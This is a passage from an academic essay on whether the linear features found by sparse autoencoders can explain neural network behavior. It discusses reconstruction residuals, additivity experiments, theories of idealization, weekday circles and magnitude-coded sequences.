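L(a, q) − L(a, q′) − L(a′, q) + L(a′, q′)

The result is zero for any score of the form g(F) + h(e), including L = 4a + 0.5q − 2. For the product, the result is 16 when a = q = 1 and a′ = q′ = −1.

Whether a and q separate also depends on which layer one examines. For these values, a·q equals |a + q| − 1, and two ReLU units can compute |a + q|. A later layer could therefore carry the product as a single direction with strength r, so that L = 4r. At that layer, the linear feature r is enough to explain the answer. In this tiny network, r is almost the same as "the answer will be yes", the sort of variable that made Franklin-Hall's explanations empty. It is still a real part of the network, and a researcher can change it without changing a or q, but explaining why r is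 1 requires both of them.

The choice of directions matters even at the earlier layer. If a and q are the coordinates of a point, the four cases are the corners of a square. A dictionary with one direction pointing to each corner rebuilds every activation from a single active direction, so no residual remains on these inputs. Two of the directions always go with yes and the other two with no. The product example therefore shows both that a residual can matter only in combination with a feature and that a poor choice of features can make a network look inseparable.

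### Do the effects of features add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how nearly the effects of features add up in real language models. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one place in the model, removed various subsets, and recorded a score such as how strongly the model favored the correct verb. They used 256 subsets to fit a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each feature, and tested it on 128 others. They measured the share of the variation in the score that the formula failed to predict. For L = 4·a·q, with all four cases equally common, that share would be 1. For L = 4a + 2·a·q it would be 0.2, because the formula captures the first term, which has a variance of 16, but not the second, which has a variance of 4.

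Across six tasks and three models, the median share was between about 1.5 and 8 percent at the main layers and between 11 and 32 percent at the earliest layers tested. The share usually fell with depth, though on one copying task in Llama 3.1 it rose from 20 to 26 percent. Ma and colleagues point out that it may fall partly because less computation remains after later layers.

They also compared the features with other sets of directions that span the same space and have the same sum. The autoencoder's features had the smaller unexplained share in all 18 comparisons. In the model Mistral-7B, the share on verb agreement was 2 percent for the features and 12 percent for the other directions, but on number comparison the two shares were nearly equal. This is evidence that autoencoders usually find directions whose effects separate better than those of arbitrary directions, which favors target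 decomposition among the features. The decomposition holds best for small changes, since halving the amount removed brought the effects closer to a sum in eight of nine cases.

The effects added up much less well in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions, each for a different layer of Llama 3.1, and added them in 1,024 combinations. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Summing the directions' individual effects left about 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39 percent. The results varied by subject. The pair terms cut the unexplained share from 92 to 57 percent in chemistry but raised it from 77 to 93 percent in law.

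These numbers don't mean that 64 percent of a model's behavior comes from interactions. A run with the same number of directions that fitted the formula to 256 combinations instead of 512 gave 78 percent, so part of the share is probably fitting error. Measuring accuracy may also create interactions, because an answer is either right or wrong. Even when the directions' effects on the underlying scores add, one direction may change an answer only if another has already brought it close to changing. Still, anyone who combines steering directions cares about the answers, and the separate effects are a poor guide to those.

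Neither experiment tests whether features interact with the residual. When Ma and colleagues remove features, they keep the rest of the activation fixed, including e. In the product network, the score is 4a on prompts where q is 1 and −4a on prompts where q is −1. Both are additive, so their measure would be zero on every prompt, even though the answer always depends on q. Their result therefore doesn't answer Rice's objection in the case that matters most for ignoring e, where the features interact with the residual. Testing for that interaction would require varying the features and the residual together.

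### Replacing several layers at once

Researchers often want to describe many layers with autoencoders at once, and errors at different layers could interact too. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, replaced the activations at several layers with reconstructions and measured the rise in the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. They then subtracted the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone. If four replacements each raise the loss by 0.5 alone but together raise it by 1.2, the result is −0.8. A result of zero means that the damage is additive.

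On Pythia-1.4B, a small openly available model, the result for ordinary autoencoders was large and negative, so replacing four layers together did much less damage than replacing each one separately would suggest. One likely reason is that each layer passes much of its information to the next, so separate autoencoders describe and damage some of the same information.

Poduval and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by fitting a linear map, plus a constant, from each selected layer to the next one and training the later autoencoder only on what the map failed to predict. (They call this the residual, but it is different from e.) With at least 80 active features per token, the damages came much closer to being additive. So some of the apparent interaction between layers came from how the autoencoders divided up the information. This supports the reply to Rice, because a better choice of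 parts made the system look more separable.

Additive damage can still be substantial, however. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, replacing four to seven layers one after another raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new method, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary autoencoders. In the usual units, even the smaller rise means that the probability of the actual next token typically fell to between a half and a third of what it had been, so whatever the autoencoders left out at those layers mattered to the model's predictions. On Pythia, the new method reconstructed less of the activations' variance than ordinary autoencoders did, but often preserved the model's predictions better. It did worse than ordinary autoencoders on Pythia when few features were active and the layers were replaced in sequence, and it usually did worse on a test of removing unwanted information.

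### Many dictionaries for one direction

Model decomposition can fail even when an autoencoder leaves no residual. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for a signal that lies along a single direction v. If an autoencoder limits only the number of active features, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct such a signal exactly.

The proof uses pairs of directions that lean away from v on opposite sides. Let u be a direction at right angles to v, and take

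d1 = 0.5v + 0.87u and d2 = 0.5v − 0.87u

Both d1 and d2 have length 1, up to rounding. To rebuild 5v, a dictionary can use v with strength 5, or d1 and d2 with strength 5 each, because their sideways parts cancel. Pairs that lean away from v at any other angle below 90 degrees also work, with different strengths. The direction u can be any direction at right angles to v.

The pair is a small example of what Rice calls holistic distortion. Together d1 and d2 describe the signal perfectly, but the part of each that lies along u corresponds to nothing in the signal. Removing d1 takes away 2.5 units along v and leaves 4.3 units along u uncancelled. In four of the models in the paper, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage from removing the whole feature. The features that looked most important were mostly of this kind.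 In the five worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second training run.

The direction v is well defined, and the trouble comes from how researchers train the autoencoder, so this doesn't show that the network itself is inseparable. The pair needs a total strength of 10, while v alone needs 5, so a penalty on total strength favors v. Adding such a penalty to autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the share of top features that recurred across runs from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Setting the dominant direction aside before training had a similar effect.

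The proof also covers only a signal along a single direction, while an ordinary activation contains signals along many. Even after the researchers set the dominant direction aside, only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred from one run to another. The others could have failed to recur because of a similar freedom of choice among directions, or because each run happened to find different features. For now, an accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that any particular feature in it is accurate.

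## Whether relevance depends on what is being explained

A dictionary of accurate features may be enough to explain one thing about a network but not another. In the yes/no network, for example, the nonlinear structure q makes no difference to the answer when the feature a is present, but it changes the exact value of L. The claim that a residual doesn't matter is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the residual doesn't matter to. The danger is that a researcher who is free to choose what to explain can choose something that linear features happen to be enough for.

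### One network, several questions

The yes/no network computes L = 4a + 0.5q − 2, where q lies between −1 and 1. Within that range, q is irrelevant both to why the network said yes on one input with a = 1 and to why it says yes when a is present and no when a is absent.

Many language models don't simply pick the token with the highest score. They turn the scores into probabilities and draw the next token at random. For two answers, the usual formula is the logistic function:

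P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

With a = 1, moving q from −1 to 1 raises L from 1.5 to 2.5 and the probability of yes from 0.82 to 0.92. The chance of a no falls from 18 to 8 percent, so q matters a good deal to someone asking how often the network will say no. Under the criterion drawn from Woodward's theory, whether q matters likewise depends on the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.11, every swap of one value of q for another passes. With ε = 0.05, about 28 percent of randomly chosen swaps fail.

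Features in real networks also vary in strength. Suppose that a can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, that q can take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and that the two are independent. We can then work out how often someone who ignores q would predict the wrong answer:

1. The network answers yes when 4a + 0.5q is greater than 2, which means when a is greater than 0.5 − q/8.
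2. Someone who ignores q predicts yes when a is greater than 0.5.
3. The prediction is wrong only when a falls between 0.5 and 0.5 − q/8. This gap has width |q|/8, which is also the probability that a falls inside it.
4. The average of |q| is 1/2, so the prediction is wrong on 1/16 of inputs, or 6.25 percent.

All the errors occur when a is between 0.375 and 0.625, the band in which q can change the answer. A quarter of inputs fall in this band, and the prediction is wrong for 25 percent of them. One researcher could truthfully report that a predicts the answer correctly about 94 percent of the time, and another that a predicts it poorly when the decision is close.

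These figures hold only for inputs on which q stays between −1 and 1. Unfamiliar text might push q below −4, and the network would then answer no even with a = 1. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a real case in which new inputs exposed a hidden dependence. In 2021 a group led by Alex DeGrave studied networks that detected a viral respiratory infection on chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. An explanation that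 mentioned only the lungs might have looked adequate on the original images, but it would not have warned of this failure.

### Leaving out causes that matter

Strevens allows an explanation to misdescribe only factors that make no difference to what it explains. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, which outlines the view of her 2017 book, also allows it to misdescribe some factors that do make a difference, because the world is causally complicated and people need simple patterns to understand it. On her account, we understand a phenomenon when we grasp a causal pattern that it embodies and that is relevant to what we want to know. A causal pattern is a regularity, causal in Woodward's sense, that has limited scope and may have exceptions.

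Any phenomenon embodies many such patterns. Potochnik gives the example of a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The rising pressure in the can fits the ideal gas law, and the heat in the car fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, because sunlight enters through the windows more easily than infrared radiation leaves. Which pattern is explanatory depends on whether one asks about the pressure in the can or the heat in the car.

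Potochnik therefore judges a false assumption by its role in a model and by the model's purpose. Biologists who want to understand how natural selection contributed to a trait may assume an infinite population, which eliminates genetic drift, even if drift had some influence on the trait. The same assumption would be useless to biologists who want to understand drift. If biologists want to include every important influence on the trait, the assumption is acceptable only if drift was not important.

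She does not discuss neural networks, but her example applies to them. A researcher may set the residual e to zero to study how a "French" direction contributes to French output, but not to study what the residual contributes. A researcher who wants to know everything that matters to the output may set e to zero only if e turns out not to matter. Researchers who say that a set of features "explains" a behavior rarely specify whether they mean that the features contribute to it or that nothing else does.

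Potochnik allows an explanation to isolate one cause only if the neglected cause has not swamped it. In the network with a graded feature, q changes the answer on 6.25 percent of inputs, so Strevens would count it as a difference-maker on those inputs. Potochnik could still accept "the network outputs yes when a is above one half" as an account of how a controls the answer. But if the formula contained 8q instead of 0.5q, ignoring q would give the wrong answer on 43.75 percent of inputs, which is little better than guessing, and nobody could reasonably say that the network followed the simple rule. Swamping has no exact threshold, so cases between these two may be hard to decide.

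### Does the falsehood itself help?

Potochnik goes further and claims that an idealization can help us understand something because it is false. In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), she argues against veritism, the view that an explanation has to consist of truths or approximate truths. One of her examples is the use of game theory to explain cooperation among things as different as bacteria and governments. These explanations have to assume something about how a strategy spreads, and they falsely assume that it spreads in proportion to its success. Replacing this assumption with a species' actual genetics would make the explanation more accurate about that species, but the explanation would no longer show what the species has in common with governments. She thinks the false assumption is informative as well as convenient, because it indicates that the real system of inheritance does not stop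 the species from fitting the pattern.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that falsehoods are only a convenience. Their three-step test is to show first that the idealization only makes a calculation easier or a feature easier to notice, then that a more accurate model yields the same insight with more work, and finally that the idealization gives the insight only insofar as it agrees with the accurate model.

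Their main example is the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles don't interact. A more accurate equation, with N for the number of particles and k for a constant, is

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + ...

The term B/V corrects for interactions between pairs of particles, C/V² corrects for interactions among three, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large for a given amount of gas, so these terms almost vanish. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the first correction is about half a percent. The accurate equation is therefore enough to show that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas. If the terms had not shrunk, the ideal gas law would have been wrong to leave interactions out.

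Defenders of idealization may say that without the false assumption, scientists would have been less likely to notice that the interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa answer by imagining people who realize that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only after they picture the particles as a community that has banished Einstein. The picture helped them, but it would be strange to call it a valuable contribution to knowledge. This is a good objection to crediting a falsehood with whatever it happens to bring to mind, but Potochnik's claim is narrower, since she thinks the falsehood has to reveal a pattern that really exists. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the existing examples can be interpreted their way, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on their opponents.

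The philosopher Insa Lawler holds a related view, which Potochnik describes as saying that idealizations enable understanding without being part of it. Potochnik objects that a model of cooperation must represent inheritance somehow, so its false assumption is part of what it represents. She concedes that veritists could probably defend some version of their view and agrees with them that explanations need some standard of accuracy.

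For neural networks, Sullivan and Khalifa's accurate calculation is always available, and it takes less computation than the idealized one, which also requires running an autoencoder. Setting e to zero therefore saves no computation, and its only benefit is a description short enough for a person to read. Sullivan and Khalifa would call this a gain in legibility, meaning that the description itself is easier to understand. Potochnik would count this gain as part of understanding the network.

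Both sides would require checking whether e disturbs the pattern in question, so the dispute has little effect on which experiments to run. It has more effect on how to judge the result when e matters a little. According to Potochnik, Khalifa thinks that representing any difference-maker more accurately always improves understanding, so adding q to the account of the graded network would be an improvement. Potochnik thinks the addition could make the account worse for someone interested in the role of a. Her claim seems doubtful for a formula with one extra term, but a residual in a real language model consists of thousands of numbers, and a list of them would hide any pattern.

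### All the relevant detail

Some philosophers who study mechanisms put more weight on detail than Potochnik does. In 2020 Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued that more detail makes a mechanistic explanation better if the detail is relevant. They state what is to be explained as a contrast, such as why the network output yes rather than no, and a complete explanation would include every factor relevant to that contrast and no others.

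In these terms, the calculations above show that when a = 1, q is irrelevant to why the network said yes rather than no, but relevant to why the probability of yes was 0.92 rather than 0.82. Researchers choose the contrast, but the network then determines whether q is relevant.

Craver and Kaplan's view allows researchers to leave out relevant factors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists omit details for good practical reasons. He treats leaving out a relevant factor as a practical concession, whereas Potochnik thinks the shorter explanation may be better.

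Leaving out irrelevant detail can make an explanation more informative, because the condition that q is above −4 covers many more inputs than the exact value of q does. Craver and Kaplan could therefore agree with Strevens about why the network answered yes. They would disagree with Potochnik about the graded network, where q is relevant to some of the answers and an account that mentions a but not q is incomplete.

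### Must an explanation cite only real things?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself rather than the software around it, to trace the causes step by step, to be falsifiable, and to be "ontic", meaning that it consists of real entities. They contrast ontic explanations with those that use idealizations, which may not correspond to reality, to make something easier to understand or predict. On a strict reading, an explanation that includes the claim e = 0 would fail the ontic requirement.

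They also distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the network's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness rules out explanations that produce the same outputs through different activations. But it doesn't rule out empty explanations, since the dictionary with two directions for every number in the activation would satisfy it.

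Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what it will be used for, although their requirement sounds strict. Guaranteeing that a system is safe takes more precision than steering it crudely. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

These commitments are compatible if an explanation may cite only things that really exist in the network, while its purpose determines how much of the network it has to cover. A researcher could then leave the residual unmentioned when it is small enough for her purpose, but she could not claim that it is zero. Lawler's distinction suggests a looser alternative, in which the researcher assumes that the residual e is zero to find the explanation but leaves that assumption out of the explanation itself. Ayonrinde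 and Jaburi propose neither solution.

Their paper is more specific about when a pattern of activation represents a property. Following Jacqueline Harding, they require that the pattern carry information about the property, that the network use this information, and that inserting the pattern could make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. A direction could meet all three conditions even if the residual also affected the network's behavior, so a linear feature can represent a property without being sufficient to explain that behavior.

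Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. Getting a list of directions from an autoencoder is therefore no evidence that the network represents everything as directions.

### Simple models of complicated models

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher used idealization to defend methods that do not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard. His main example is LIME, a program that explains a single decision of a complicated model. LIME alters the input many times, records the model's decision each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a photograph, it grays out different regions to find which ones affect the decision. In one case a model appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it was responding to snow in the background.

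Critics say this kind of explanation is only a rationalization, because the weighted sum is a different computation from the one the model performed and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and gives slightly wrong predictions, yet it helps people understand gases. He argues that LIME's falsehoods, like a scientist's idealizations, can make the account simple enough to follow, flag factors that make no difference, and set aside real influences so that one pattern stands out.

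Fleisher's defense also applies to linear features, though he did not apply it to them himself. LIME's weighted sum is over parts of the input rather than directions in activation space. But a network that runs on an autoencoder's reconstruction, like LIME's simplified model, performs a somewhat different computation from the original network. If Fleisher is right, that difference alone isn't a sufficient reason to reject the explanation. But his argument doesn't show that any particular simplification is good, and he admits that different methods often disagree about which features mattered to the same decision.

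His list of benefits also shows that a zero can mean either that a factor makes no difference or that it makes a difference the researcher has decided to ignore. Someone who sees only the zero can't tell which. Readers can rely on e being irrelevant if the researcher set it to zero for the reason Strevens gives, but not if she did so for Potochnik's reason. By Sullivan and Khalifa's test, the zero is a reliable sign of irrelevance only if the computation that includes e gives the same result.

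Researchers can also try to explain the part of the world a network learned about, rather than the network itself. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argued that approximate explanations of a model can improve scientists' understanding of what the model predicts, as long as scientists acknowledge the approximation and test the resulting claims. However, Oh and Jin argued in June 2026 that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to show how the phenomenon itself works.

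Oh and Jin imagine two models that predict a phenomenon perfectly, only one of which has an internal structure like that of the phenomenon. A faithful explanation can describe each model correctly, so neither accurate predictions nor faithful explanations show which model resembles the phenomenon. The argument extends to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits. For example, if a medical network represents the severity of a disease as a single direction, that doesn't show that the disease itself varies along a single scale. Oh and Jin think such findings can suggest hypotheses, provided that there is independent evidence or a way to test them. Their argument is less damaging to claims about networks themselves, because researchers can look inside a network and intervene on it.

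### Does this make the claim too easy?

If relevance depends on the question, someone could always look for a question that linear features answer well. Suppose a researcher tests the graded network, finds that ignoring q gives the wrong answer on 6.25 percent of inputs, and discards those inputs. She can now say that a explains the answer on all the remaining inputs. But this method would work for any feature. A feature unrelated to the answer, which predicted it correctly half the time by chance, would also "explain" every remaining answer once she had discarded the other half of the inputs.

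Potochnik's requirement that the phenomenon embody the pattern helps block this move. One must be able to state a pattern's scope without first checking whether the explanation worked. "When a is below 0.375 or above 0.625, a alone determines the answer" meets this condition and covers 75 percent of inputs. Anyone can test it on new inputs by changing a and q. "When ignoring q gives the right answer, a alone determines the answer" is true of any network and any feature. The pattern also has to be causal, so a feature that merely correlates with the answer doesn't count.

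The choice of purpose can also make a weak result look strong. Suppose a model refuses a request when a graded "harmful request" feature is strong enough, and the residual affects close cases as q does. An error rate of about 6 percent might be acceptable for describing how the model treats typical requests. But people who want to get around the refusals will look for requests close to the threshold, where the rate is nearer 25 percent. A researcher who wants to know how well the model will resist these people can't use the lower figure, even if typical requests interest her more. She should decide on the range of inputs and the acceptable error before she runs the test.

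A narrower explanandum can also leave the original question unanswered. In a model that places the days of the week on a circle, a single direction might be enough to explain why the model answered with a day rather than a month, but not why it answered Tuesday rather than Wednesday. The day-or-month question is legitimate, but a researcher who set out to explain how the model counts through the week, and switched to that question only after the single direction failed, has not shown that the circle can be ignored in explaining the counting.

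## What happened when the omitted structure was removed or changed

After choosing an explanandum, a researcher still has to measure how the omitted part affects it. Some experimenters have removed the whole residual e and then put parts of it back. Others have changed one structure, such as the circle of days, and observed the effect on the output. For each structure, we need to know whether changing it altered the network's behavior, and whether a list of linear features would have explained that behavior equally well.

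### Putting parts of the residual back

The most direct evidence on the residual comes from the 2024 study in which Engels and colleagues split e into linear and nonlinear error. They ran the replacement test at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and measured how much the model's loss rose. Then they added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the rise disappeared.

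Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activation and 2.4 with the reconstruction. If adding back the linear error lowers it to 2.2, that removes half of the increase, and the other half comes from leaving out the nonlinear error. In the experiment, each part accounted for roughly the share of the increase expected from its size, though the linear error may have accounted for slightly more.

The nonlinear error affects the later layers, so an explanation of how well Gemma predicts text can't treat it as harmless noise. But it harms predictions no more than its size suggests, which gives little support to the idea that it contains especially important nonlinear structure. Because the loss is averaged over many tokens, the result doesn't show whether the omission makes every prediction slightly worse or ruins a few of them.

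The damage may be uneven. The study's headline result is that a linear function of the activation accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in the length of the residual e, though the figure ranged from 70 to 95 percent across the autoencoders tested. Larger and smaller autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens. The residual is therefore reliably long on some tokens and short on others, so a researcher could test the tokens with the longest residuals separately.

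### Errors compared with random changes of the same size

Any large enough change to an activation will raise the loss, so it helps to compare an autoencoder's reconstruction error with a random change of the same length. Wes Gurnee did this in 2024. As Engels and colleagues recount, he found that replacing the activation with its reconstruction raised the loss more than the random change did, and he called the reconstruction errors pathological. This seemed to show that autoencoders leave out something the model particularly relies on.

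Two follow-ups in the same year, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and the other by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, used a different baseline in GPT-2. They moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. The reconstruction errors no longer did more damage than the baseline.

The baseline probably matters so much because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. In 3,600 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about a sixtieth (1/√3,600) of its length along any given direction. If the later layers respond mainly to a limited number of directions, little of a random vector will lie along them. The difference between two real activations is more likely to lie along directions that the model uses.

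The later result makes the residual e look less strange, but e is still relevant. If omitting e does as much damage as an equally long step along a difference between real activations, then omitting it is like changing the input somewhat, which the model is supposed to respond to.

### Small changes that leave the output alone

However, later layers don't respond to every change. In 2024 Jett Janiak and his colleagues described stable regions around the activations that a language model produces on ordinary text. Inside such a region, a small change to the activation has little effect on the output, but at the boundary the output changes rapidly. In 2025 Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim studied where in a model these regions, also called activation plateaus, emerge.

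Plateaus can help justify treating the residual as zero. They resemble the bound on q in the yes/no network, where any q above −4 gave the same answer. If the actual activation and its reconstruction lie on the same plateau, the residual e makes little difference to the output, and a researcher can explain why without listing what e contains.

But the residual e is often not small. Unexplained variance compares squared lengths, so an autoencoder that explains 75 percent of the variance leaves a residual about half as long as the activation's typical distance from its average (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5). Even at 99 percent, the residual is about a tenth as long. The loss on Gemma rose appreciably, so some reconstructions must have left the original activation's plateau. Evidence that small random changes do nothing is therefore weak evidence about e, which is longer than those changes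 and doesn't point in a random direction.

### Moving a day around its circle

Experiments on the residual as a whole can't show which kind of structure matters. The most thoroughly tested specific nonlinear structure is the circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked language models 49 questions about days, such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would get by guessing, even though it also arranges days and months in circles, so a network can contain a circle that it can't use for this task.

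In the two better models, the researchers changed the day inside the activation. They fitted a linear map that gives the position of the prompt's day on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they wrote Thursday's position into the plane of the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average across all prompts. They then compared the model's scores for the originally correct answer and the answer that would be correct for Thursday.

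In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than copying over the five directions along which the activations varied most. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in its favor. The researchers also tried positions that no weekday occupies, at many angles and distances from the center. At layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

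The circle therefore made a difference, and for these prompts the rest of the activation at that token could be held constant at its average. That average still contained whatever the prompts had in common, including that they were questions about days. The experiment shows that the plane was enough to determine the day, given that the model was already doing this kind of task.

### Could several linear features replace the circle?

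The researchers agree that the circle is linear in the sense that two directions span its plane, but they argue that the plane doesn't divide into two separate features. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. The circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both nonzero.

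The researchers also found these circles with sparse autoencoders, by grouping similar dictionary directions. When they repeated the intervention at layer 8 of Mistral with the plane from the dictionary, the average gap was 2.01 instead of 2.58. Most of the circle was therefore already in the dictionary's features rather than in the residual. A list of the active features omits how they fit together, even when e is small.

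Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a dictionary can capture such a curved structure, which they call a manifold. A small group of directions can span the space that contains the whole curve, as two directions span the circle's plane. Or the features can tile the curve, each active on only one stretch of it. Either way, several linear features together encode a position on the curve, and reading that position from their strengths requires knowing which features belong together.

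Tiling seems to occur in practice. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that the model tracks the number of characters on the line as a position on a curve, and that families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches. They intervened on the count to check that the model relies on it. A list of the active features would give the approximate count but would not show that the features for 20 and 25 characters are neighbors on the curve. That omission matters much more for explaining how the model compares the count with the line width than for explaining a particular line break.

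### Seven spokes instead of a ring

If position on the circle carries information continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful. The 2024 study suggested that it is, since phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation in Mistral toward Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fitted curves through activations, steered along them, and found that distances along the curve matched distances between the resulting output probabilities.

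Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the continuous reading in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Most of their reported numbers come from Llama. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved around it in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The response was smoother when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, and they think this explains the smooth behavior that Wurgaft and colleagues saw.

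They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 moves the activation at layer 28, combining changes in all directions into one number. This sensitivity had a low point at each of the seven weekdays, and each low region stretched inward and outward from the circle. The weekdays thus seem to sit on seven plateaus, and sensitivity is higher between them.

Next the researchers looked for information stored between the days on the circle. Stating a clock time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about weather or dust produced shifts of similar size. They then steered the weekday's activation while the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it up to halfway toward the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving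 it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, which they derived from late and early phrasings, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. As prompts became more evenly divided between two days, the activation stayed close to the line from the circle's center to one day's point, but moved toward the center. At an even split, it was 21 to 27 percent closer to the center than when the prompt clearly indicated one day. Seven linear features, one for each day, would behave roughly this way if their strength reflected confidence. The paper's results on ordinary web text also favor a sum of features. Activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, but much of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter from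 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

This is surprisingly good evidence for linear features, given that weekdays are the standard counterexample to them. The seven directions would overlap because they lie in one plane, but an explanation that gave only the active day and its strength would lose little information about these outputs. The evidence has limits. Gupta and colleagues found that the scores for words such as "Monday" contribute substantially to the sevenfold pattern, although they don't fully account for it. They are also unsure whether low sensitivity reliably marks activations that the model naturally produces. Finally, there are only seven weekdays, whereas a concept that varies continuously, such as color, might fill the spaces between the directions.

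The circle may also matter less to the calculation than it appears. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but doesn't add by moving around it. To find the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight in base ten to get 14, then converts that into February. The components that do the addition have repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whereas moving around the circle of months would require a period of 12.

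This is compatible with the results of the earlier interventions. If the plane of the circle stores which month the question mentions, then changing the month stored there will change the answer, however the model then does the addition. The interventions support the view that the model reads the month from the plane, but they don't show that it uses the distances between months around the circle. An explanation of how Llama counts through the months may be able to omit the circle's shape.

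### Sequences stored by magnitude

Nested shells are a more serious problem for linear features. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and his colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it, to repeat the sequence. The smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at its own order of magnitude rather than in its own direction. The researchers showed that the networks used this code by learning the scale for each position and using it to change individual tokens. Larger networks learned ordinary linear representations.

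A toy version shows why this is awkward. Suppose a network stores two letters in one number, h = 10·s1 + s2, where s1 and s2 stand for the first and second letter and are 1 for A and −1 for B. The four sequences become:

| Sequence | h |
|---|---|
| AA | 11 |
| AB | 9 |
| BA | −9 |
| BB | −11 |

The sign of h gives the first letter, but no single threshold on h gives the second, which is A when h is 11 or −9 and B when h is 9 or −11.

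Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs h 10 percent too small, about the same shrinkage as in Gemma Scope's reconstructions. Then 11 becomes 9.9, which is closer to 9, so the network reads AA as AB, and BB as BA. The reconstruction explains 99 percent of the variance, yet the second letter is wrong for half of the sequences. In this network, the residual makes a difference only to the second letter.

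Linear features describe h in the sense that it is a sum of two features, with strengths of 10 and 1. But these features share a direction, so the two letters don't have separate subspaces. Csordás and his colleagues concluded that the same was true of their smallest networks. An interchange intervention that copied h from another sequence would change both letters. To change only the second letter, an experimenter has to know the strengths and add or subtract 2.

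The networks that store sequences this way are tiny, and the larger ones in the same study didn't need to. So the result is strong evidence against the claim that networks always use separate directions, but weak evidence that large language models often don't.

### Which word plays which part

Large models have to represent word order. If an activation were only the sum of a direction for "cats", one for "chase" and one for "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. One proposed solution is to combine each word (the filler) with its position (the role) before adding.

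McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a formula of this kind, the tensor product representation:

h = W(f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + ...) + b

Each f is the vector for a filler, and each r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r. W is a matrix of weights that maps the result to the network's coordinates, and b is a constant offset.

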